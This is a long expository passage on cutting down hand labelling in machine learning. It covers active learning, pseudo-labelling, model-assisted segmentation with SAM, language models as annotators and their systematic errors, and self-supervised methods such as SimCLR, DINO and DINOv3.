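Weak supervision is of little use when nobody has written about the images. Zero-shot CLIP did poorly at finding tumours in images of lymph nodes, and the web has few captions from which it could have learned to do so. Hospitals do have radiologists' reports for some scans. Ratner and colleagues used 18 labelling functions to turn 3,851 such reports into labels for chest X-rays. On a scale where guessing scores 50, a network trained on these labels scored 72.0 at separating normal from abnormal X-rays, and one trained on hand labels scored 76.2.

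Even a good report usually describes the scan as a whole and does not outline the abnormal area. Other medical images have no report that contains the needed label, so Gulshan and colleagues had to pay ophthalmologists to grade photographs of the retina.

A factory inspection camera might take a million pictures of the same type of metal part, with no text describing them. Sales records could show which parts customers returned, but an inspector would still have to find and mark the cracks.

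## Can models choose or write the labels?

An inspector can't mark the cracks in a million pictures of metal parts, but a model trained on a few hundred marked pictures can pick out the ones most worth labelling next, label the clear cases, or draw marks that the inspector only has to correct. Language models can also label text from written instructions, without any labelled examples. These methods all reduce hand labelling, but people still have to label some examples themselves to measure how often the model is wrong.

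### Choosing what to label

In active learning, a developer trains a model on a few labelled examples, runs it on unlabelled ones, and sends an annotator those with the least confident predictions. The developer then adds the newly labelled examples to the training set, retrains the model and repeats the process.

One measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the model's highest class probability. Another is entropy:

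entropy = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over all the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. The table gives both measures for three camera-trap photographs, using the natural logarithm.

| Photograph | Fox | Badger | Owl | 1 − highest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
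| C | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The first measure would select photograph A for an expert to label, while entropy would select B, where all three animals are still plausible. Neither measure would select photograph C.

In *Deep Active Learning*, Gashi, Deng and Elezi (2024) compared five selection methods with random choice on four image datasets, labelling 1,000 more images each round. On CIFAR-10, entropy-based selection beat random choice by 1.4 percentage points in the second round and by about 3 points later. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, random choice did better at first, and entropy was clearly ahead only after the twelfth round. On Caltech-256, entropy also started slowly but finished over 4 points ahead. None of the more complicated methods was clearly better than entropy overall.

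The largest gain, on Caltech-101, is hard to explain. By the last round, about 5,000 of the 6,084 training pictures had been labelled under each method, so the two training sets must have been mostly the same, yet entropy was still over 7 points ahead.

### Why the gains vary

A model trained on very few labels is bad at choosing which pictures to label next. *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) reports that with fewer than 100 labels on CIFAR-10, no method reliably beat random choice. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) found that the advantage over random choice also shrinks as the labelled set grows. This is because a project that labels nearly all its pictures gains little from choosing the order.

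The most uncertain pictures may also be near-copies of each other, such as ten frames of the same badger at dusk. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reviews wildlife studies and finds that the largest gains came from methods that combine uncertainty with variety. Even people can't reliably label some other uncertain pictures, such as the hazy views of Mount Fuji.

Some of the variation comes from the experiments themselves. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* notes that the reported performance of random choice differs by up to 13% between studies that used the same dataset and settings. That is larger than most of the gains from active learning. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) finds that the ranking of methods changes with the set of runs, even when averaged over many datasets.

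In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) ran over 4.6 million combinations of dataset, model, method and other settings to find out why earlier comparisons of active learning methods contradict each other. They conclude that two comparisons with different settings would agree only by chance. Practitioners rarely use active learning. In two surveys of language researchers, the main reasons were that it is complicated to set up and that they don't trust it to work. Teams can't easily check whether it works, because they would have to pay for a second, randomly chosen set of labels.

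Pretraining may also reduce the benefit of choosing which examples to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection for training language models on preferences between two answers, and found little or no benefit over random choice. It tested only one selection method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Active learning is most useful when labels are expensive. In 2021, Scale AI advertised a price of $6.40 for accurately segmenting one image, according to Gonsior and colleagues. If active learning made a fifth of 10,000 such labels unnecessary, it would save $12,800. For 10,000 one-second class checks at $10 an hour, the same reduction would save less than $6, which might not cover the cost of retraining the model.

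### Training on a model's own guesses

Pseudo-labelling uses the clear cases that active learning leaves out. A model trained on a few hand labels predicts labels for the other examples, and then trains on the predictions it is most confident about. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, describe a simple version for pictures. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program takes 64 labelled pictures and computes the usual cross-entropy loss.
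2. It takes 448 unlabelled pictures, alters them slightly by flipping or shifting them, and runs the model on them.
3. If the highest class probability for a picture is at least 0.95, that class becomes the picture's pseudo-label. Otherwise the program ignores the picture in this step.
4. The program heavily distorts the pictures that have pseudo-labels, for example by changing the colours and blanking out a square.
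5. It runs the model on the distorted versions, computes the cross-entropy loss against the pseudo-labels, and adds this to the loss from the labelled pictures.

Suppose the model gives a slightly shifted picture a 0.97 probability of being a frog, but gives the distorted version only 0.40. The loss on the distorted version is −log 0.40, or 0.92, and training raises that version's frog probability. The model therefore learns to recognise frogs in harder pictures than it could already classify. Few pictures pass the confidence threshold at first, but more do as the model improves.

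FixMatch reached an average accuracy of 88.61% on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, or four per class. With 250 labels it reached 94.93%, while an older form of pseudo-labelling, without the distortions, reached about 50%. On ImageNet-1k, FixMatch brought a ResNet-50 to 71.5% top-1 accuracy with 10% of the labels. Ordinary training reaches 56.4% with the same share of labels and 76.9% with all of them, so using the unlabelled pictures closed almost three quarters of the gap.

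The choice of which pictures to label mattered a great deal when there were very few. With one label per class on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85% depending on which pictures were labelled. When Sohn and colleagues chose the most typical picture of each class, the median was 78%, and when they chose outliers it was 10%, no better than guessing. Choosing typical pictures is the opposite of uncertainty sampling, and its better result fits the finding by Sorscher and colleagues that small datasets should keep their easy examples. But the method isn't practical, because ranking the pictures by how typical they were required models trained on all the labels.

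CIFAR-10 also makes the task easier than it is in most projects, because every unlabelled picture belongs to one of the ten classes. Unlabelled pictures from a wildlife camera trap, for example, show hikers, cars and empty grass as well as animals.

### How errors reinforce themselves

Suppose the model gives a photograph of a badger a 0.96 probability of being a fox. The photograph passes the threshold, and training on it as a fox raises the fox score for it and for similar badgers. Some of those badgers then pass the threshold too, and training on them strengthens the error. Only the few hand-labelled badgers counteract it.

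FixMatch limits this in two ways. The high threshold keeps out many wrong labels, and accuracy fell by more than 1.5 points when Sohn and colleagues set it low. The distortions stop the model from simply repeating its prediction on the same picture. When the researchers replaced the heavy distortions with slight ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and collapsed to 12%. But neither safeguard removes an error the model makes confidently, as with the badger.

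### Drawing masks with a model

People can catch such errors if they check the model's work. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) describe how Meta had people and a model outline objects in photographs together. The model, SAM, draws a mask when someone clicks on an object. Meta used it to collect masks, retrained it on them, and used the improved model to collect more.

| Stage | What people did | Time per hand-made mask | Masks | Pictures |
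|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Clicked on objects and corrected the masks | 34 seconds, falling to 14 | 4.3 million | 120,000 |
| Semi-automatic | Added objects that the model had missed | 34 seconds | 5.9 million | 180,000 |
| Automatic | Nothing | – | 1.1 billion | 11 million |

In the assisted stage, professional annotators clicked on points inside or outside an object and touched up the result with a brush and an eraser. The team retrained SAM six times, and the average time per mask fell to 14 seconds, less than a fifth of COCO's 79. The average may make the process look slightly faster than it was, because the team encouraged annotators to move on to the next picture once a mask took more than 30 seconds.

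In the second stage, the model filled in the masks it predicted with high confidence and the annotators added the rest. The time per mask rose back to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were harder to outline.

In the last stage, the program placed a grid of 32 by 32 points on each picture and had SAM propose masks for every point. A point on a shirt could belong to the shirt or to the person wearing it, so SAM could return several masks for it. The program kept the masks that SAM rated as accurate and that barely changed when the cutoff for including a pixel shifted slightly, then removed duplicates, leaving about 100 masks per picture. The released dataset, SA-1B, contains only these automatic masks.

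Based on the times in the table, annotators spent between 72,000 and 96,000 hours drawing masks in the first two stages. COCO took 85,000 hours in all, so Meta got about 440 times as many masks from a similar amount of work. Drawing 1.1 billion masks by hand at 79 seconds each would have taken 24 million hours and cost $241 million at $10 an hour.

To check mask quality, Mintun and colleagues had professionals correct every mask in 500 pictures. For 94% of the masks, the intersection over union between the original and corrected versions was above 0.9. Earlier studies found agreement of 0.85 to 0.91 between two human annotators. The comparison favours the model because the professionals started from its masks instead of drawing their own, and they may have left small errors uncorrected.

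SA-1B's masks mark the boundaries of objects but have no class names, so a mask doesn't indicate whether the object is a fox or a badger.

### Leaving only the hard cases to people

Meta's next model, *SAM 2*, extended the method to video. In the final stage, annotators also corrected automatic masks that had failed a check (*SAM 2*, 2024). *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) added names, so a user can type "yellow school bus" and get a mask for every yellow school bus in the picture. Each training example therefore needs a picture, a phrase and a complete set of masks.

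The work is divided much as Su and colleagues divided box drawing. One model proposes a phrase and SAM 3 draws the masks. A checker then accepts or rejects each mask, and another check determines whether any object is missing. If so, a person fixes the masks.

People did all the checking at first and produced 4.3 million picture-phrase pairs. Carion and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images, on the checkers' answers. For judging masks, the model agreed with the majority of human checkers 77.7% of the time, and a single person did so 75.0% of the time. For spotting missing objects, the figures were 81.1% and 81.8%. Models did most of the checking in the next phase, which added 122 million pairs.

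The team timed four ways of labelling pictures of food and drink, a subject they had kept out of the models' training data.

| Method | Average time per pair | Object in the picture | Object not in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person draws every mask | 90 seconds | 236 seconds | 71 seconds |
| A person starts from the model's masks | 86 seconds | 205 seconds | 70 seconds |
| People check, then correct | 50 seconds | 207 seconds | 30 seconds |
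| Models check, people correct | 23 seconds | 152 seconds | 6 seconds |

The model's masks alone saved four seconds. Dividing the job into separate checks saved 36 more, and having models do the checks saved another 27. Most of the saving came from phrases that didn't match anything in the picture, which made up 88.5% of the phrase-image pairs. When the object was there, people still spent two and a half minutes on each pair. In video, starting from the model's masks made the work 40% slower, but annotators found 9% more objects.

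Carion and colleagues also tested whether the checking was necessary. They trained SAM 3 on food pictures whose masks were unchecked, checked by models, or checked and corrected by people. The unchecked masks helped a little. The model-checked masks were nearly as good as the human-checked ones, and the gap closed as the amount of data grew. That result depended on mixing in older high-quality data, much of which people had checked. Without that data, the human-checked masks remained better by a clearer margin.

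A new subject can still require human labellers. The model that looks for missing objects usually did worse than people on new kinds of picture until it had trained on a few thousand human labels for those pictures. SAM 3 itself has trouble with specialised terms, such as types of aircraft and medical vocabulary.

### Language models as annotators

Text labelling is easier to hand over to a model, because a language model can follow the same written instructions as a person. Experts using Snorkel had to turn their knowledge into small programs, but with a language model they only have to describe each class. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues showed that ChatGPT was better than crowd workers at several text classification tasks, as Volkov and colleagues note. Other researchers soon reported similar results for GPT-4. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes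 that language models do worse and vary more on subjective questions.

Models are attractive as labellers because they are cheap. If a post and its instructions come to 500 tokens (pieces of words) and a model costs $1 per million tokens, labelling 100,000 posts would cost $50. Paying people $10 an hour to do the same work, at 10 seconds a post, would cost about $2,800. These figures are assumptions, but even a model 20 times as expensive would cost less than people.

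Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested whether researchers would reach the same conclusions from such labels as from human ones. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, which produced 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

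For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, 26.3% of the hypotheses with no real effect appeared to have one. Of the real effects, it missed 31.7% and reversed the direction of 4.3%. Averaging the error rates for the two kinds of hypothesis gives

(26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 31%

The smallest models were wrong about 50% of the time, nearly as often as random labels (53%). Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect size was off by 41% on average.

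On several tasks, even accurate models, with F1 scores above 0.93 out of 1, led to the wrong conclusion more than half the time. A dishonest researcher could also easily get false results on purpose. By choosing among the models and a few wordings of the instructions, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect.

The 31% probably overstates the harm from replacing people. The study treats the human labels as correct, but errors were most common when the result from those labels was close to the threshold for statistical significance, where a second team of people might also have reached a different conclusion. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and better models have appeared since. But *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds that newer leading models still disagree widely, so a researcher's choice of model can change the result.

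### How a small error becomes a false finding

Suppose that 20% of the posts in each of two online groups are insulting. A model misses 10% of the insulting posts in both groups. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts in the first group but 15% in the second, where people use more slang. The share of posts it flags is

flagged share = true share × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

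This gives 0.18 + 0.04 = 22% for the first group and 0.18 + 0.12 = 30% for the second. The model labels 90% of the posts correctly, but a researcher would report an 8-percentage-point difference that does not exist. Labelling more posts would only make the false result look more certain.

If the false alarm rate were the same in both groups, the model could not create a difference where none exists, but it would shrink a real one. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to consider systematic errors separately from random ones, even when the model's labels agree well with human labels.

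*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) found large systematic errors in three open 7-billion-parameter models. Zephyr missed 73% of offensive tweets, while Mistral flagged 60% of the tweets that were not hate speech. Zephyr's estimate of the share of tweets that were hate speech matched the human labels exactly, because its misses and false alarms cancelled out. Anyone who checked only that share would have thought the model worked well. Rewording the instructions did not fix the errors across the three models. Larger models may do better.

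### How a labelling model's mistakes pass to the next model

A network trained on the flagged posts would learn to treat slang as a sign of an insult, because that rule fits its labels. Crowd workers make some different mistakes from one another, which partly cancel out, but a single model tends to make the same mistake on every similar post. If that model also labels the test set, copying its mistake raises the network's measured accuracy.

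A network can still end up better than the model that labelled its training data. Li's team assumed otherwise when it gave up on having programs choose ImageNet's pictures. In the food experiment, SAM 3 eventually did better than the combination of models that had produced and checked its new labels. Carion and colleagues credit the high-quality older data also used in training, which could correct some of the mistakes. A second model can also catch the first model's errors if it makes different ones, and for some tasks, such as arithmetic, a program can check the answer.

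### How many hand labels are still needed?

To measure a model's error rate, someone has to label a random sample by hand and compare. If the model is wrong on a share e of the n sampled examples, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(e × (1 − e) ÷ n)

For an error rate of 10%, 100 hand labels give a margin of error of 5.9 points either way, 1,000 give 1.9 points and 10,000 give 0.6 points. The size of the whole dataset hardly matters, so 1,000 labels are about as informative for 100 million posts as for 100,000. The examples chosen by active learning can't simply serve as the sample, because they are harder than average.

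A single overall error rate would not have revealed the problem with the two groups. The researcher needs a sample from each, and then can correct the estimates by rearranging the formula:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

For the second group this gives (0.30 − 0.15) ÷ 0.75, or 20%, which is correct. Estimating the miss rate takes far more labels when a class is rare. If only 2% of posts are insulting, a random 1,000 contain about 20 of them, and an estimated miss rate of 10% would have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 2 points takes about 860 insulting posts, or about 43,000 labelled posts chosen at random. Labelling a larger share of the suspicious posts reduces the total needed, provided the researcher knows each post's chance of selection and adjusts for it.

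Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using a limited number of hand labels. With 100 hand labels alone, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they added model labels without correction. The lower rate is weak evidence that the hand labels were informative, because random labels had a false positive rate of only 8%. A small or uninformative dataset produces few false findings because it produces few findings at all. With 1,000 hand labels alone, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%. Statistical corrections that combined both kinds of label reduced false positives to the expected level, but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

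A thousand hand labels are cheap if anyone can write them. At 10 seconds each and $10 an hour, they cost $28. Collecting seven grades for each of a thousand retinal photographs, at 30 seconds per grade and $100 an hour, would cost about $5,800.

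## How can a model learn without labels?

Active learning and pseudo-labelling both start from a hand-labelled set, but self-supervised learning can start from unlabelled data. A program hides part of each example and trains a network to predict it, so the right answer comes from the example itself. Developers can pretrain the network this way on as much text, audio or imagery as they can collect, and they need labels only to fine-tune it.

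### Filling in the gaps

The simplest version for text is to predict the next word. Given "The fox crossed the road", the program shows the network "The fox crossed the" and treats "road" as the correct class. The loss is cross-entropy, as in supervised training, with one class for every word in the vocabulary. This five-word sentence provides four training examples, one for each word after the first.

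*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) instead hid words inside a text, so that Google's network could use the words on both sides to fill each gap. To adapt BERT to a new task, a developer adds one output layer and fine-tunes the network on labelled examples. BERT set records on eleven language tasks. On one, judging whether a sentence follows from another, it reached 86.7% accuracy, 4.6 points above the previous best.

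Hidden parts of a picture are harder to predict than hidden words. In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra explain that a network can give a probability to every word in a vocabulary but not to every possible patch of a picture. A network that predicts pixels usually gives one answer per patch and is penalised more the further that answer is from the truth. If a hidden patch is equally likely to be black or white, grey gives the lowest expected squared error, the usual penalty, even though it is certain to be wrong.

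He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, showed that pixel prediction can still teach a network a lot. Their program hides 75% of a picture's patches, leaving 49 of the 196 in a 14-by-14 grid. If only a few patches were missing, the network could mostly copy colours from their neighbours, but with three quarters missing it has to work out roughly what the picture shows. After fine-tuning on the ImageNet-1k labels, their largest network reached 87.8% top-1 accuracy, the best result at the time without outside data. The fine-tuning used all 1.28 million labels, though, so the method improved accuracy without reducing the number of labels used.

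### Matching two copies of a picture

Instead of filling gaps, SimCLR teaches a network to recognise that two altered copies come from the same picture. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* describes the training step:

1. The program makes two copies of each picture in a batch, and crops, recolours and blurs each copy at random.
2. The network turns each copy into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a small extra network reduces this to 128.
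3. The program computes how similar each copy's 128 numbers are to those of every other copy.
4. For each copy, the network has to give the highest score to the other copy of the same picture. The loss is almost the same as CLIP's contrastive loss, with a second copy in place of the caption.

A batch of 4,096 pictures makes 8,192 copies, so each copy has one right match and 8,190 wrong ones.

The alterations determine what the network can ignore. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour alone without recognising anything. Recolouring the copies prevents this. The researchers measured the effect of recolouring with a linear probe, which freezes the pretrained network and trains a single new layer on ImageNet's labels. Stronger recolouring raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but it lowered the accuracy of an ordinary supervised network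 from 77.0% to 75.7%.

Matching also teaches the network to discard information that a later task may need. In one experiment, the researchers rotated copies by one of four angles during pretraining. A classifier could identify the angle 67.6% of the time from the main network's output but only 25.6% from the extra network's, about the same as guessing. SimCLR therefore throws away the extra network after pretraining.

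### Matching a slowly updated copy

The wrong matches in SimCLR prevent collapse, in which a network gives every picture the same output. Two copies of a picture would then always match, but the network would have learned nothing. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, found a way to avoid collapse without any wrong matches. Their method, DINO, uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher:

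1. The program cuts two large crops and several small ones from a picture. The student sees all of them, and the teacher sees only the large ones.
2. Each network gives every crop a set of probabilities over a large number of categories, which have no names.
3. The program computes the cross-entropy loss, using the teacher's probabilities for a large crop in place of a label for the student's other crops. From a small crop of a fox's ear, for example, the student has to predict how the teacher classified most of the fox.
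4. The program changes the student's parameters to lower the loss, then updates each of the teacher's parameters:

teacher = λ × teacher + (1 − λ) × student

Since λ starts at 0.996, each step initially moves the teacher only 0.4% of the way towards the student. The teacher is in effect an average of many recent versions of the student, and it was more accurate than the student throughout training. When Caron and colleagues used an exact copy of the current student as the teacher, accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1%, the same as guessing at random among 1,000 classes. With the slow average, accuracy was 72.8%.

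DINO also adjusts the teacher's scores in two ways before turning them into probabilities. Centring subtracts each category's average score over recent pictures. Sharpening divides the scores by a small number, which exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose that there are three categories, that the teacher's scores for a fox photograph are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the recent averages are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. If sharpening divides by 0.05, the probabilities are as follows:

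| Adjustment | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Centring only | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

With sharpening alone, the fox and almost every other picture go into category 1, because its score is always high. With centring alone, the three probabilities are nearly equal whatever the picture shows. With both, the fox goes into category 2, where it scored higher than pictures usually do. Caron and colleagues found that training collapsed if they left out either adjustment.

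*LeJEPA* (2025) presents a method that trains smoothly without such devices. It is simpler but not yet more accurate. Its 600-million-parameter network reached 78.5% in a linear probe after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, while DINO had reached 80.1% in 2021 with 85 million parameters.

### How many labels does pretraining save?

The SimCLR paper pretrained networks on all the ImageNet-1k images without using their labels, then fine-tuned them on 1% of the labels (about 13 per class) or 10% (about 128 per class). The table gives top-5 accuracy.

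| Network | Method | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels only | 48.4% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50 | FixMatch (pseudo-labels) | – | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide | SimCLR | 85.8% | 92.6% |

With 1% of the labels, SimCLR pretraining raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 27 points, to within five points of what the same network reached with 10% of the labels and no pretraining. With 10% of the labels, pretraining added only 7.4 points, and FixMatch did slightly better than SimCLR.

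The paper also reports that its widest network outperformed AlexNet using a hundredth as many labels. Pretraining explains only part of this result, because the network was also eight years newer and had six times as many parameters.

Two features of the experiment make the saving look larger than most projects could expect. The "unlabelled" pictures were ImageNet's, so people had already checked that each one showed one of the 1,000 classes. The small labelled sets also had the same number of pictures from every class, which a project can't arrange without first finding out what its pictures show.

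The savings in speech recognition were far larger. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) hid stretches of audio and trained a network to pick the right sound for each gap from a set of candidates. They pretrained it on 53,000 hours of unlabelled recordings, then fine-tuned it on ten minutes of transcribed speech. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, it got 4.8% of the words wrong in the clearer test set and 8.2% in the harder one. When they fine-tuned it on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech's transcribed speech, the error rates were 1.8% and 3.3%, so using 5,760 times as many labels removed about 60% of the errors. At $10 an hour, if transcription takes no longer than listening, ten minutes of labels would cost $1.67 and 960 hours would cost $9,600.

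That result depended on having plenty of unlabelled audio. *data2vec* (2022) compares smaller networks that pretrained on only 960 hours:

| Transcribed speech | wav2vec 2.0, clear / harder | data2vec, clear / harder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9.1% / 15.6% | 7.9% / 12.3% |
| 1 hour | 5.5% / 11.3% | 4.6% / 9.1% |
| 10 hours | 4.3% / 9.5% | 3.9% / 8.1% |

The first hour of transcripts helped much more than the next nine. All of these systems also used a separate language model that had learned from text which words tend to follow each other, so the ten minutes of transcripts were not their only source of English. A language with few recordings and little written text would not get the same benefit.

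### DINOv3 and its rivals

By 2025, self-supervised image networks were competing with the best networks trained on labels or captions. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) describes a Meta network with 6.7 billion parameters. In training, a student network has to match a teacher network's output for whole pictures, as in DINO, and also for patches hidden from the student.

After about 200,000 steps, further training made the network better at classifying pictures but worse at segmentation, which means giving every pixel a class. In an early version of the network, the similarities between patches of a picture had shown more clearly which patches belonged together. The team therefore added a loss that keeps the similarities close to those in the early version. This raised the average overlap between predicted and hand-labelled regions on ADE20k, a set of everyday scenes, from 50.3 to 55.7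 out of 100.

The next table compares the finished network with two networks trained on captions, SigLIP 2 from Google and Perception Encoder from Meta, and with ViT-22B, a Google network trained on a version of JFT. In each test, researchers froze the network and trained one new layer on labels. ViT-22B's figures come from a slightly different procedure.

| Test | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder | ViT-22B |
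|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original labels | 88.4% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet, ReaL labels | 90.4% | 90.5% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Plant and animal species (iNaturalist 2021) | 89.8% | 82.7% | 87.0% | – |
| Segmentation (ADE20k) | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.9 | – |

DINOv3 roughly ties with the other models in the table at naming objects and is well ahead at segmentation. Captions and class names seldom indicate where objects are, so training on them does less to teach a network to track location. Siméoni and colleagues describe the other models' datasets as human-annotated, which is misleading because JFT's labels came from a partly automatic process and the captions came from the web. The table doesn't show how DINOv3 would compare with a network trained on billions of hand labels.

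Later comparisons found similar results. For outdoor scenes, *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) reports a score of 74.68% for a DINOv3 network with 840 million parameters and 66.05% for a supervised network with 3 billion. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Among networks of the same size, the choice of pretraining changed the score by up to 4.7 points, and self-supervised networks scored higher than caption-trained ones. For marking tooth decay, *DinoDental* (2026) found almost no difference, with 78.66% for DINOv3 and 79.15% for the best supervised network.

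Captions may be worth adding to self-supervision. In *TIPSv2* (2026), a network trained on captions beat a DINOv3 network of the same size on four of six image tests, even though DINOv3 had a teacher with six times as many parameters, trained on 15 times as many pictures.

Caption-trained networks have also done well inside language models that accept images. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* ranks versions of SigLIP 2 in the top nine places. The training pictures may explain this as much as the captions do. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained self-supervised networks and CLIP on the same pictures and found that the largest self-supervised networks matched CLIP at answering questions about images.

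### Choosing the pictures is also supervision

DINOv3 learned from unlabelled but carefully chosen pictures. Its developers built the training set from three parts, the first two drawn from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures. For the first, a program grouped similar pictures and drew evenly from the groups, which left 1.7 billion. For the second, it searched the pool for pictures that resembled those in selected existing datasets. The third consisted of public datasets, including ImageNet with its labels removed. Batches containing only ImageNet-1k pictures made up 10% of training.

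Siméoni and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training networks on different selections for a fifth of the usual number of steps. The table gives the networks' linear-probe accuracy.

| Training pictures | ImageNet | Species (iNaturalist 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8% | 70.1% |
| Drawn evenly from groups | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Similar to existing datasets | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| Final mixture | 87.2% | 87.0% |

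Selecting pictures made little difference on ImageNet but added 17 points on identifying species, probably because a random sample of Instagram has few pictures of most plants and animals. Drawing evenly from groups of pictures needs no labels and accounts for much of the gain. The rest depends on datasets people assembled, often by checking each picture. The program that formed the groups also relied on DINOv2, an earlier network whose developers had used existing datasets to choose its training pictures.

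In 2021, Meta pretrained its SEER network on a billion random Instagram pictures without labels. After fine-tuning, it reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.4% for the hashtag-trained network of Mahajan and colleagues.

### Does a picture teach more than its label?

LeCun has long argued that self-supervision works because it asks a network to predict more. Synced (2019) quotes LeCun's view that the number of examples a network needs depends on how much information it has to predict. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a 2022 interview, LeCun puts an ImageNet label at a little less than 10 bits. The picture itself contains far more. At 224 by 224 pixels, with three colours and 8 bits per colour, it has

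224 × 224 × 3 × 8 ≈ 1.2 million bits

which is about 120,000 times as many as the label.

But the number of bits in a picture is a poor measure of how much a network can learn from it. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly the same, so many of the bits are redundant. Others record the position of each blade of grass, which doesn't help to tell a fox from a badger. A picture of random static has as many bits as a photograph and is harder to compress, but a network can't learn anything about animals from it.

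SimCLR is a good test of the argument because its task involves few bits. Picking the right match out of 8,191 copies gives the network about 13 bits (log₂ 8,191), hardly more than a label. SimCLR still gets more varied training from each picture, because the task changes with every pass through the pictures while a label stays the same. But it works better when the program destroys some of the colour information, which is hard to explain if more bits are always better. Getting better at the matching task didn't reliably help either. One version of SimCLR found the right match 92.1% of the time and scored 57.0% on ImageNet, while another did so 87.8% of the time and scored 64.4%.

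Pixel prediction has not consistently beaten the other methods, as it should have if the number of bits were decisive. On tooth decay, a masked autoencoder scored 75.24%, over three points below DINOv3. But *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) reports that an improved masked autoencoder, trained on 2 billion web pictures, matched or beat DINOv3. So a network can learn as much from predicting pixels as from matching, but neither result suggests that it learns thousands of times more. LeCun himself later proposed having networks predict a summary of the hidden part instead of its pixels, which leaves out most of those 1.2 million bits.

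The argument works better for text. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes up to 17 bits, and a word usually matters more to the meaning of a sentence than a pixel does to the content of a picture. A 500-word film review offers hundreds of such predictions, while a positive-or-negative label for the whole review gives one bit.

### Are hand labels still indispensable?

In 2021, Emam and colleagues wrote that self-supervision could dramatically reduce the number of annotations a project needs. But they expected human annotation to remain indispensable as long as developers usually pretrained a network and then fine-tuned it.

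That judgement has not held up for pretraining. DINOv3 learned from pictures without using their labels and does as well as the best supervised networks on many tasks. Emam and colleagues also cited studies in which self-supervision added little accuracy when labels were plentiful. DINO was already a partial exception, since its pretraining raised a small network's accuracy from 79.9% to 81.5% even with all of ImageNet's labels.

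Labels still matter after pretraining. DINO may put most foxes in one category and most badgers in another, but someone has to name the categories. Labels also specify which distinction the network should learn. The same camera-trap pictures could be sorted by species, sex or time of day, and pretraining doesn't indicate which one a biologist wants. With a caption-trained network, a written class name can replace these labels, but only for things that people often write about. Language models also need further training after learning to predict words, so that they give the answers people want.

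The amount of labelling needed depends on the task. Meta AI's *Introducing DINOv3* says developers can adapt the network with "a small amount of annotated data", and Fergus's British wildlife classifier, which used about 150 labels per class, is an example. But DINOv3's record score of 66.1 for detecting objects in COCO required a new 100-million-parameter component. Siméoni and colleagues trained this component on boxes around objects in 118,000 COCO pictures, after training it on an even larger labelled dataset.

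Developers also need labels to find out whether pretraining has worked. The SimCLR team compared different alterations by training classifiers on ImageNet's labels, and Siméoni and colleagues learned that long training was damaging their network when they saw its score on hand-labelled regions fall. Their pretraining loss could not have revealed the problem, because it doesn't measure how well the network separates a road from a pavement.

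## Are labels still scarce for training large language models?

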